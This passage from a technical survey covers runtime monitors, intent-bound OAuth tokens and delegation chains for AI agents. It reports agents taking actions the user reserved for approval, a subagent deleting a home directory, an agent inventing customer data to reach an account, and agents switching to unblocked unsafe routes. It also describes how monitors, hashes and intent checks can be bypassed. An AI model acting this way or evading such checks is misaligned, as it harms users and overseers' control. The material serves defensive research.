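During a run, the monitor uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if the chance is below a threshold θ. In the stove example the chance is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the model's prompt. It can also stop the agent altogether. On household tasks, the choice made a large difference:

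| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning gives the best balance between preventing accidents and letting the agent complete its work, but it guarantees nothing, because the model may ignore it. Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevents most accidents, but it does so by blocking most of the work.

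False alarms are also a problem. In tests on a driving simulator, the monitor flagged no safe runs at θ = 0.3, but 75 per cent of them at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each set of probabilities from 30 runs, but they calculate that a statistical guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

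Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor sees the steps so far. It has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

- The policy judges each run on its own.
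- If the policy rejects the beginning of a run, it rejects every continuation as well, because the program might stop at any point.
- If the policy rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

Schneider proved that a policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. A monitor that can only halt a program therefore can't enforce a liveness property such as "every approved invoice eventually gets paid", because no finite record of the program's actions can violate it.

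Adding a deadline to the rule that an agent must pay a bill makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by halting the agent, because the deadline would pass with the bill unpaid. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines the theory for such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Monitors can also have more power than Schneider assumed. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can suppress an action without ending the program, or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could close the file that Agent-C can only flag, but finishing a task that requires judgement, such as choosing a replacement flight, would be much harder.

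#### Why one trace cannot prove secrecy

Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of people who are about to lose their jobs, then books a meeting room for twelve. If it chose the room because the list has twelve names, anyone who sees the booking can learn how many people will lose their jobs. The trace may be identical if the agent would have booked the same room whatever the list contained, in which case the booking reveals nothing about the list.

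To tell them apart, one has to compare runs. Strict secrecy requires that if only the secret changes, outsiders see the same thing:

visible(run with secret *s*) = visible(run with secret *s*′) for all *s* and *s*′

This breaks Schneider's condition that whether a run satisfies a policy must depend only on that run, so no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly this requirement, though it can enforce a stricter one. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and blocks every message in the second. The rule keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also prevents an agent that has read an invoice from emailing the manager to say that it has paid.

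Schneider's theorem doesn't apply to compilers and theorem provers, because they analyse every possible run of a program. A check of the whole plan can therefore prove properties that a monitor can't. For example, Soteria's verifier proved that every write is followed by a read.

### What happens after a block

Conformance alone doesn't show how much work an agent can still finish under a monitor. The *safe success rate* (SSR) is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule:

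SSR = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ)

For task *i*, *R*ᵢ is 1 if the result is correct and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule. The "success" column in Soteria's results is the same measure. *OSGuard* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer. In one task, the agent must clear the YouTube history from a browser and passes only if it leaves the rest of the history alone.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known evidence that blocking unsafe actions doesn't lead agents to complete tasks safely. According to a summary by Dantas and colleagues, the verifier blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed under 5 per cent of tasks correctly without breaking a rule, because they switched to unsafe routes that the verifier didn't block. The details of the experiment support a narrower conclusion.

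Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, in 2,970 runs overall. One version of the agent acted directly. In two others, the same model also planned each step and then reviewed its own proposed action. The reviewer's instructions included the company's policy in only one of these two versions. In both, the reviewer was a language model, not a program that tests formal rules. An audit then checked for three kinds of violation: acting before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without confirmation, and inventing data such as a customer number.

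| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed | No verifier: SSR | Verifier with policy: completed | Verifier with policy: SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low rates. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the verifier seems to have helped.

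The 94 per cent figure covers only GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the verifier rejected that share of rule-breaking proposals. Yet the audit found invented data in 93.7 per cent of that model's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted the search and gave the agent access to an account. A verifier probably wouldn't have helped, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. To block such searches, Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result.

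They also conclude that agents rarely recover after a block, but their own figures make this less clear. When the verifier rejected at least one action and no tool returned an error, agents completed 18.7 per cent of tasks. With no rejections or errors, they completed 21.3 per cent. The models failed most tasks even without a rejection, and rejections alone made only a small difference. Completion fell to 7.7 per cent when rejections and tool errors occurred in the same run. The evidence is firmest for the "tax" in the study's title, which is the extra processing needed for planning and checking. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

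#### Does the result generalise?

The Agent-C experiments provide some support for this. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against a written policy. On retail tasks, DynaGuard lowered safe success for all three open models, with Qwen3-32B falling from 25.5 to 9.6 per cent. But on airline tasks, it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B and raised safe success for the two smaller models.

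Formal rules did much better on the same benchmark:

| Model and tasks | No guardrail: SSR | AgentSpec: SSR | Agent-C: SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | Not tested | 43.5% |

Soteria's monitor was also associated with higher safe success, although its agents had a plan to guide them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains how blocking an action can help an agent finish its task. An agent that cancels the wrong order may be unable to restore it, and the task then fails. If a monitor blocks the cancellation, the order is still there and the agent can try again.

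Together, the results suggest that very low safe success comes from weak models and unreliable verifiers, not from blocking in general. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating and call for independent replication. The gain from formal rules is also small for the stronger model, which broke few rules on retail tasks even without them.

### What the guarantee depends on

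For a monitor that tests formal rules before each call, the guarantee has this form:

(every effect passes through the monitor) ∧ (its information is accurate) ∧ (the agent can't alter it) ⇒ no call goes ahead if the information available shows that it breaks a safety rule

It is hard to check every effect of a coding agent's actions because one call can run a whole program. AgentSpec inspects the program's text for commands such as "rm", which deletes files, but a program could assemble that command from separate pieces or delete the files another way. A program with internet access might also make a payment without calling the payment tool.

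A monitor can also rely on outdated data, even when its record of the agent's calls is accurate. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data their rules depend on. In the manager's office, a coworker might pay the printer's invoice just after the monitor confirms that it is unpaid, and the agent would then pay it again. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the invoice and make the payment as a single operation.

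Finally, the agent must not be able to change or bypass the monitor. AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, the software that also runs the agent. A coding agent that can write to the folder containing the rules can change them, whether because an attacker told it to or because it was trying to get past an error. It is safer to run the check on a gateway, a separate server that every tool call must pass through and that can also check signed tokens. The agent must then have no other way to reach the tools, such as a password for logging in to them directly.

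## Tokens that bind an action to a declared intent

Most online services check that a request is legitimate using a *token*, a short piece of data sent with the request. Many of these tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an app act for a user without knowing the user's password. Several recent proposals add a statement of intent to the token, so that a service can compare each request with the stated task.

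### What an ordinary access token asserts

Suppose the office manager connects an invoicing app to her company's payment service. An *authorisation server* shows her the permissions the app wants, called *scopes*, and she agrees. The server then signs an access token for the app. In simplified form, it might contain:

```
{
  "issuer": "login.example.com",
  "subject": "invoice-app",
  "audience": "payments.example.com",
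  "expires": "10:05",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:write"
}
```

When a request arrives, the payment service verifies the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scope. If all four are valid, it treats the request as the manager's own. Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy.

The token shows only that this app may use these permissions until 10:05, not why the app is making a payment. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, argues that OAuth relies on a link between the user's decision and the app's fixed code. When the manager presses "Pay" beside an invoice, the code pays that invoice. An agent breaks this link because it chooses its own calls. If several agents inside one app share a token, the payment service also can't distinguish the agent that reads invoices from the one that pays them.

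### From a registered workflow to a payment

Agentic JWT takes its name from the JSON Web Token, or JWT, a common format for signed tokens. It gives each agent its own identity and adds the current task to the token. Goswami (2025), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, later described the design as a detailed protocol. For the manager's invoices, it would work like this:

1. An administrator registers a workflow with the authorisation server. The workflow lists the steps in order (read the invoices, check the suppliers, get approval, pay) and can name the agent that may perform each one.
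2. The app registers its agents. For each agent, the server stores a public key and a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of its input changes.
3. When the payment agent tries to make a payment, a small library inside the app intercepts the call. It computes the agent's hash again and requests an *intent token* for the "pay" step, listing the steps already completed.
4. The authorisation server compares the new hash with the stored one. It also checks that this agent may perform the step and that every earlier required step is on the list. It then signs a token that lasts about five minutes.
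5. The library signs the payment request with the agent's private key and sends it with the token.
6. The payment service checks the token's signature, expiry time, scope and workflow step. It can also check the agent's signature on the request.

The hash covers the agent's configuration:

*h* = SHA-256(agent ID, prompt template, tools, settings)

A simplified intent token for the payment would look like this:

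```
{
  "issuer": "login.example.com",
  "subject": "payment-agent",
  "audience": "payments.example.com",
  "expires": "10:05",
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "agent_key": "(public key)",
  "agent_hash": "a3c7f2e8...",
  "intent": {
    "workflow": "monthly-invoices",
    "step": "pay",
    "agents_so_far": "f3e8d9c7...",
    "steps_so_far": "a7c9e2f4..."
  }
}
```

This token is harder to misuse than the first one. A thief who copies it can't use it without the agent's private key, as long as the payment service checks for the key. The agent that reads invoices can't get a token for the "pay" step if the workflow assigns that step to another agent.

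But the token doesn't contain the manager's request. Its "intent" is a workflow step that an administrator wrote before the manager typed anything, and it includes neither her $5,000 limit nor her list of suppliers. A $9,000 payment to a stranger would also fit the "pay" step. Goswami's original paper includes a field for details of the task, such as which software project an agent is working on, but the later protocol leaves that field out of the token. The protocol's diagram of an ordinary token request shows no message to the user.

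The workflow check is also optional. The authorisation server runs it only if the app requests it, and the revised *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) keeps it off by default. A payment service can refuse tokens that have no workflow step, but the list of completed steps still comes from the app, so a compromised app could report an approval that never happened.

#### What the prototype tested

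Goswami built a prototype in which four agents find and repair known security flaws in software. Only one, the patcher, needs permission to change files. The tests covered 12 threats, including stolen tokens, skipped approval steps, prompt injection and an agent that tricks the patcher into making a harmful change. Goswami ran each scenario first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with intent tokens, and reports that the prototype blocked every threat request.

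That figure covers only Goswami's own threat cases. The paper pairs each of the 12 threats with the features meant to stop it, so the test shows that those features worked on the cases they were built for. It doesn't show how well the design would resist an attacker looking for a way around them. Goswami leaves the full results to a later publication and doesn't report the number of attempts per threat or the share of legitimate requests that the prototype refused.

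### Other things a token can fix in advance

Goswami's protocol and three of the designs below are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Individuals submitted all four, so they are proposals, not IETF standards. Each version expires after six months.

#### One exact action

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, ties each token to a single tool call. The agent first declares the tool, its inputs and the target:

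```
{
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "params": { "supplier": "printer", "amount": "3000" },
  "target": "company-account"
}
```

The token contains a hash of this declaration. When the call arrives, the payment service computes the same hash from the actual call:

SHA-256(declared action) = SHA-256(actual call)

If the two hashes differ, the service refuses the call. Changing the amount to $3,001 is enough to make them differ. Both sides must write the action in exactly the same form before hashing it. Coetzee ranks a mismatch in how they do this as the most likely serious weakness, because it could let an attacker bypass the check.

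The token is useless to an attacker who misleads the agent after the declaration. But if a malicious invoice misleads the agent before it declares the action, the agent will declare the attacker's payment and the two hashes will match. The issuer's limits on the agent's overall authority may still prevent the payment. Coetzee says the design doesn't judge whether a declared action is wise and can't stop an agent from doing harm it has permission to do.

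#### Tools with limits on their inputs

An exact declaration is impractical when the agent doesn't know the details in advance. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may use and limit the inputs to those tools. In the draft's motivating example, a token issued for checking flights also lets its holder buy a ticket on the company's card. With the new format, the issuer could list the search tool and leave out the purchasing tool.

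For the invoices, a token could allow *pay_invoice* with an amount of up to $5,000 and a supplier from a particular list. Once an issuer limits one input, the service must refuse any call containing an input that the token doesn't mention. This stops an agent from adding a different bank account, for example, in a field the issuer didn't think to restrict. But if the issuer lists a tool with no limits, the token allows any use of it. The tokens are called "attenuating" because a holder can make a narrower copy for another agent.

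#### A purpose and a number of calls

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a purpose to the token. Its sample banking policy allows the *send_money* tool for two purposes, "pay_bill" and "send_payment". Each token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance.

The language model chooses the purpose itself, so a misled model can choose "pay_bill" for an attacker's bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore don't treat the choice as evidence of good behaviour. Tying a token to a purpose only prevents the agent from using it for a different one. The call budget also gives limited protection, because the conditions for issuing a token don't cap how many an agent may request.

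A separate check, similar to CaMeL's labels, gives stronger protection. The policy marks some inputs as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and the system refuses a call if a sensitive input's value came only from untrusted text.

#### A classification of the request

All of these designs need someone or something to turn the user's request into a declaration. Zhu and Wang's *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses a classifier, which can be a set of rules, a language model or both. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the classifier produces an *intent certificate* that allows the agent to read and summarise those records. The gateway then hides the export tool from the agent and checks each call against the certificate. The gateway stores the certificate as a record, and the agent normally sends only the certificate's ID.

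Only the user's own message can produce a certificate, so text in an attachment can't add permissions. Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only the search, and the gateway issues the second after the user chooses a record.

A call must satisfy both the certificate and the organisation's standing policy:

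accepted calls = (calls the policy allows) ∩ (calls the certificate allows)

A mistaken certificate therefore can't give the agent more authority than the policy does, but it can allow actions the user never requested if the policy permits them.

#### A type of action, signed by the user

In *The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026), the user or their organisation signs the limits before the agent acts. The sample token lasts 512 seconds and lets an agent trade US shares during market hours, with at most $5 million in a single order and $50 million in total holdings. The manager's request needs a limit on the total like this one. To enforce it, the gateway has to keep a running total, and Williams doesn't specify how.

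The draft offers little evidence that the design works. Williams describes eight rounds of research that were "peer-reviewed by Grok", a language model from xAI. A UK patent application, GB2603013.0, is pending, and Goswami has one pending in the US. Either could complicate adoption if companies needed a licence to use the design.

#### A whole plan

A person can also approve a complete plan with a *passkey*, a private key on a phone or computer that its owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. When someone logs in, the passkey signs a random challenge from the website. To approve a plan instead, the website can build the challenge from the plan itself:

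challenge = SHA-256(plan, random number)

One touch then approves every step, and the gateway accepts only calls that match the plan. The manager's own device produces the signature, and she can see the total before any money moves.

She still has to trust the page that displays the plan, because a passkey prompt normally shows the website's name and not the content of the challenge. A compromised page could display one plan and have her sign another. She also has to read the plan carefully, which gets harder as the plan gains branches.

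#### The designs applied to the invoices

The printer's bill is $3,000 and the caterer's is $2,500, but the manager's total limit is $5,000. Suppose the printer also sends a corrected bill for $3,100. The table shows how each design would handle the correction and the overspending, assuming the payment service makes no other checks.

| Design | What the declaration fixes | Corrected bill for $3,100 | Both original bills, $5,500 in total |
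|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic JWT | The workflow step "pay" | Allowed | Allowed |
| SPT-Txn | $3,000 to the printer | Blocked until the agent gets a new token | Allowed, with one token for each bill |
| Attenuating Authorization Tokens | Approved suppliers, up to $5,000 per payment | Allowed | Allowed |
| AgentCap | The purpose "pay_bill" and one call | Allowed | Allowed, with one token for each bill |
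| Intent-Governed Tool Authorization | Payments of up to $5,000, according to the classifier | Allowed | Allowed |
| Williams's Intent Token | Limits on each payment and on the total | Allowed | Blocked, if the gateway keeps a running total |
| Passkey approval | Every payment in the plan | Blocked until the manager approves a new plan | Visible before she approves |

Most of the designs check each call against the declaration separately, so they have the same weakness as a per-payment limit, which the signature doesn't fix.

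### When the declaration is wrong

A signature shows that the key's holder approved a declaration and that nobody has altered it. But in most of these designs a server holds the key and signs what an agent, a classifier or an administrator has proposed, and the manager may never see the declaration.

Zhu and Wang's experiments show how often a proposed declaration can be wrong. They asked three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, to classify 55 requests each. The models identified the right type of action in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the right limits on which records the agent could use in only 18 to 58 per cent. Stronger models would probably do better. The gap matters because the manager is protected by the limits in her request, "up to $5,000 from approved suppliers", which are harder to identify than the action, "make a payment".

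The same models then ran the whole process, from classifying a request to proposing an action. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for. In 24 of these drafts, the agent increased an amount. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led it to propose something the request didn't justify. A certificate existed in every case, but it was too loose to rule out the draft.

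None of the 40 drafts led to a completed action, but little of this result can be credited to the certificates. None of the 108 harmless trials led to a completed action either. In a separate test with 176 scripted tasks, the underlying gateway completed no unsafe actions even without certificates, because it held risky changes for review.

A correct declaration can also allow an action that doesn't serve the user, such as paying a false invoice that is under the limit or paying a genuine one twice with two tokens. Detecting either problem requires information from outside the token, such as a record of what the printer delivered or of which invoices the company has already paid.

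### What an unchanged hash shows

Goswami describes the agent's hash as a fingerprint of how the agent is built, and it detects some tampering. If someone edits the payment agent's prompt template or gives it an extra tool, the hash no longer matches and the agent can't get a token. But the agent's behavior can change for several reasons while its hash stays the same.

Most importantly, the hash covers the prompt *template*, not the text that fills it. A template might contain the line "Pay the following invoice:" followed by a blank. The hash is the same whether the blank is filled with a genuine invoice or one with hidden instructions. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate text is hard to distinguish from an injection here. Goswami proposes checking the inserted text against rules about what each blank may contain, but has yet to test this across a range of real situations. The protocol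 also explicitly excludes the safety of the language model itself from its scope.

Tools can also change. By default, the hash covers a tool's name, description and inputs, but not its code, so a developer could rewrite *pay_invoice* to add a fee without changing the hash. Developers can include the code, but they must then register the agent again whenever the code changes. The settings may include the language model's name, but the company running the model could update it without changing the name. Even an unchanged model doesn't always choose the same action.

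The authorisation server also has to trust the app to send the correct hash. The hash isn't secret, since every service that receives an intent token can read it. An attacker who takes control of the app could modify the library to send the registered hash while running a different agent. Goswami has the library send a hash of its own code as well, but a modified library could fake that too. A special processor that certifies which software is running would provide better evidence, and Goswami includes this as an option.

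The hash also changes when an edit doesn't affect the agent's behavior. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes it just as much as telling the agent to ignore its spending limit. An unchanged hash is therefore evidence that nobody has altered the registered parts of the agent, but it is of little use for predicting what the agent will do next.

### Narrow tokens and broad tokens

A narrower declaration leaves less room for misuse but also blocks more of the work the user wants done. Zhu and Wang measured this by applying stricter limits to results they had already collected. The stricter check would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but it would also have reduced the number of useful drafts in the 108 harmless trials from 36 to 15. They designed the check after studying these failures, so it might miss others. The original 36 was low mainly because the models made 67 calls with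 the wrong format, which is a problem with the models, not the certificates.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar pattern when they compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. Both ran with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark used to test CaMeL, and stopped about the same share of attacks. But Progent's policies often limited inputs to values predicted from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

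| System, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| AgentCap | 78.4% | 74.9% |

AgentCap accepts any value for a sensitive input if a trusted source supports it, which leaves more room for unexpected values. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o, and from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. Without an attack, it lowered task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

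These results are good, but they came from favourable conditions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, so the lists of permitted purposes suited the requests that followed. A company would have to decide which purposes to permit before knowing what its staff would ask for. The researchers ran each test once and didn't try attacks designed to defeat AgentCap. The tests on AgentDojo also didn't separate the declared purpose from the check on where inputs came from, so it is unclear how much the declared purpose contributed. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used inputs the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or text from sources it hadn't marked as untrusted.

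Narrow tokens are less disruptive if the agent can request a new one whenever a call fails. When the printer corrects its bill to $3,100, the agent declares the new amount and continues. But if the server approves these requests automatically, an agent misled by an attacker can get a new token just as easily. The narrow token then still protects against theft and alteration, but the issuer's broader policy determines what the agent can do.

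Asking the manager to approve each new token would keep the limit tight but interrupt her whenever a detail changed. Zhu and Wang warn that attackers could send so many plausible approval requests that reviewers stop reading them carefully.

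## Passing a declared intent from agent to agent

A token that suits one agent's task may be too broad for the next agent. On larger jobs, a coordinating agent often divides the work among *subagents*, which may divide it again. Each handoff passes on a description of the work and the authority to use certain tools. The authority is a list, so software can check that every item on the recipient's list is also on the sender's. But a language model rewrites the description at each handoff, and no exact test can show that two versions mean the same thing.

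A subagent may receive only a summary of the user's request and call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool then can't connect the call to what the user authorised. Surapani and colleagues call this the *transitive delegation problem*.

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. A subagent with access only to the project folder could not have done the same damage.

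### Authority that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway that computes each agent's authority, so the agents can't set it themselves. A *scope* *S* has four parts: the resources *R* an agent may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that it must not take in one session. At each handoff, the gateway combines the sender's scope with the one for the recipient's role:

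*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Permissions can only disappear and prohibitions can only accumulate. Here is how this could work for the office manager's invoices, with three agents in a row:

| Agent | Its role allows | Its scope after the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read, pay and email, using invoices, the supplier table and the company account | The same |
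| Finance agent | Read and pay, using invoices, the supplier table, the company account and payroll | Read and pay, using invoices, the supplier table and the company account |
| Invoice reader | Read, using invoices and the mailbox | Read, using invoices |

The finance agent's role includes payroll, but the coordinator had no access to payroll to pass on.

The session also has a declared intent Ψ, which the person or program starting the session writes in advance. It lists the resources *R*_Ψ and action types *A*_Ψ that the task needs. For the invoices, it might allow reading and paying but not emailing. Muruaga's intent-refinement proposition is:

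If *R*_Ψ ⊆ *R*(*S*) and *A*_Ψ ⊆ *A*(*S*), then for every action *a*, Admit_Ψ(*a*) ⇒ Admit_S(*a*)

If the intent admits an action, the action's resource is in *R*_Ψ and its type is in *A*_Ψ. Both sets lie inside the scope, so the scope admits the action too. The reverse doesn't hold, since the coordinator's scope includes email and the intent does not. Adding an intent can therefore remove permissions but not add them.

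The gateway checks the proposition's condition when the session starts, but the condition can fail further down the chain. For example, the intent includes paying, but the invoice reader's scope does not. The reader still can't pay, because the gateway requires every action to pass separate scope and intent tests.

A declared intent only restricts what an agent may do, with one exception. It can lift a ban on combining two types of action if it explicitly includes both. For example, if company policy forbids reading documents and emailing outsiders in the same session, an intent that lists both would allow the combination. Whoever writes the intent can therefore relax that part of the policy.

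*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result for whole chains by induction: if each grant is no broader than the one before it, the last is no broader than the first. The paper requires a credential check at every handoff.

Muruaga's software gave the expected answer in all 99 test chains, which had two to eight handoffs. A separate test on AgentDojo inserted an attacker's tool call into 609 runs, and 18 of the attacks succeeded. In 14 of those, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, so a list of permitted action types can't separate the two. For example, an attacker's action could create a calendar event when the user's task also involved writing data. The protection lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 without them.

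### Narrowing with signed blocks

In the Agent Identity Protocol, an agent can narrow a token without contacting the server that issued it. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds the token from a series of signed blocks. In simplified form, the invoice task might produce these:

```
Block 0, signed by the manager's system
  tools: read_invoice, pay_invoice
  budget: $5,000
  maximum handoffs: 3

Block 1, signed by the coordinator
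  recipient: finance agent
  tools: read_invoice, pay_invoice
  budget: $3,000
  context: "pay the printer's June invoice"

Block 2, signed by the finance agent
  recipient: invoice reader
  tools: read_invoice
  budget: $0
  context: "check the amount due"
```

The tool's server verifies every signature and checks the call against the limits in every block. If the finance agent added an email tool to Block 2, the server would reject it because the earlier blocks don't include that tool. When the task ends, the last agent can add a block recording the result and cost.

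In Prakash's tests, the verifiers rejected all 100 attempts to widen a token's scope and all 600 attacks in a broader set, which included forged and expired tokens. Each handoff adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took about 2 milliseconds of a 2.7-second task.

The budget, however, is a ceiling for each token, not a running total, so the coordinator could give two agents $5,000 each. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the surrounding software. Muruaga's gateway does keep running totals, such as the number of irreversible actions, but none of them adds up payments.

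The *context* field must explain why the agent is delegating the work. A verifier rejects an empty field but has no test for a misleading one. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes purposes comparable by arranging them in a hierarchy. An agent with the purpose "contract.summarize" can pass on "contract.summarize/format", but not an unrelated purpose. This check is exact, but it works only for labels defined in advance, so it can't be applied directly to the manager's request, which is a sentence.

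### How a condition gets lost

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents that aren't under attack exceed a user's instructions. Each of their 600 office tasks combines work the agents should do with actions the user wants to approve first. In one, the agents must check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payments until the user approves, even though the payment tool is available throughout.

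These are the averages for five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Several agents working as peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Supervisors help agents finish their work, but the agent that acts then receives a rewritten version of the user's request. The third level barely increased the number of completed tasks, but it raised the rate of reserved actions by 8 percentage points.

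Xu and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of losses of the user's condition happened at the first handoff, even with three levels of supervisors. Deeper hierarchies didn't lose the condition more often, but their agents were more likely to act after it was gone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula in which each handoff loses the same share ε of the intent, so the loss after *k* handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With an illustrative ε of 3 per cent, five handoffs lose about 14 per cent. Unlike Xu and colleagues' results, the formula implies that losses are spread almost evenly along the chain.

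Using a better model as the supervisor doesn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the condition in 44.7 per cent of its multi-agent runs, more than any other model, but it rarely took a reserved action. When Sol supervised agents running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, reserved actions occurred in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent when every agent ran on Sol.

A condition can also stay in the text but stop having any effect, which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls *constraint drift*. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company. The handoff calls the approval "a formality", and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but tries to send the document anyway. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 per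 cent of handoffs no longer presented such a requirement as binding. The researchers designed the tests to put pressure on the requirement, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Checking meaning at each handoff

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes a central service that checks each handoff and signs a new token. Besides a scope, the token contains the text of the task and an *intent vector*, a list of numbers that summarises the text so that similar texts get similar numbers.

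Patil defines seven properties, six of them deterministic:

- Authority never grows.
- The original policy rules stay in force.
- An auditor can trace every action back to the user.
- Revoking a token limits further damage.
- Agents make only the calls on an approved list.
- Agents return only approved types of output.

Model checking found no violations of these six in 2.7 million states of the design.

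The seventh property, that each subtask preserves the user's intent, is probabilistic. Although the token contains a vector, the check that Patil describes compares the texts directly. It always uses the user's original request, so small changes can't accumulate unnoticed from one handoff to the next:

1. A filter rejects subtasks containing words such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the request.
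3. If the model finds a contradiction, the service still accepts a subtask that contains an ordinary work word, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no forbidden word.

The last rule is there because the small model often mistakes a change of topic for a contradiction. The rule also gives an attacker an easy way past the model.

| Test of the intent check alone | Harmful subtasks caught |
|---|---|
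| Untrained model, government examples | 1.7% |
| Untrained model, 150 benchmark attacks | 13.3% |
| Model trained on 190 government examples | 88.3% |
| 23 carefully paraphrased attacks | 13% |

The 88.3 per cent comes from cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from its training. Patil also lists it as the trained model's score on the 150 benchmark attacks, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage. The trained model wrongly flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless subtasks before the last rule corrected them.

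The full system caught all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless requests. But the limits on calls and outputs achieved the same result without the intent check, which mainly helped by stopping some attacks earlier. Patil also wrote the benchmark and designed each type of attack to be detectable by at least one of the checks. Patil acknowledges that an attack with harmless wording, a permitted call and a permitted type of output would get through.

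Some subtasks are impossible to judge from their wording. One of Patil's examples is "Generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns", which could help an agency check its decisions or help it deny more claims.

### What a record can establish afterwards

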